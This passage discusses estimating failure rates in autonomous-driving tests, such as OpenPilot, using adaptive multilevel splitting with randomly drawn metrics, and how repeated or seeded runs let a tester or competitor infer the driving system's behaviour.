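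To use AMS, the tester can draw one metric for each search and average the resulting estimates. At 29,700 runs per search, as in the earlier example, 20 draws would take 594,000 runs. Changing the metric within a search would require all the metrics to share a common scale, because AMS has to compare their scores.

Norden and colleagues tried neither a random metric nor a model of random behaviour in their OpenPilot test. Nobody appears to have published a driving test that estimates a failure rate with randomly drawn metrics. The closest methods are Zhang and colleagues' bandit algorithm and the Envelope Q-learning that Wu and colleagues used, both of which search for failures without estimating their rate.

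### What repeated runs give away

Norden and colleagues don't say how much more a random f would leak. A tester learns nothing new by rerunning a scenario if the system and the metric are both deterministic, but learns a little more about a random system's behaviour with each rerun. After 100 runs of scenario A, a tester would see two separate groups of scores and could estimate the crash rate at 20%, give or take 4 percentage points. A competitor might guess that the software chooses between two manoeuvres in this situation, and would know how often the choice ends in a crash.

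Letting the tester set the seed also reveals which parameter changes affect the score, because the tester can hold the seed fixed and change one parameter at a time. The manufacturer can't prevent these comparisons by scrambling the seeds, though scrambling wouldn't harm AMS, which only needs the same pair of scenario and seed to give the same score.

Drawing the metric at random offers little protection if the tester can repeat scenarios. If there are six equally likely metrics and the car behaves the same way every time, the tester needs 14.7 runs on average to see all six, and then knows as much about that scenario as if the simulator had returned every metric at once. The manufacturer could prevent this by using a secret rule that always assigns the same metric to the same scenario. Even then, the tester could shift a starting position by a millimetre and probably get one of the other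 five.
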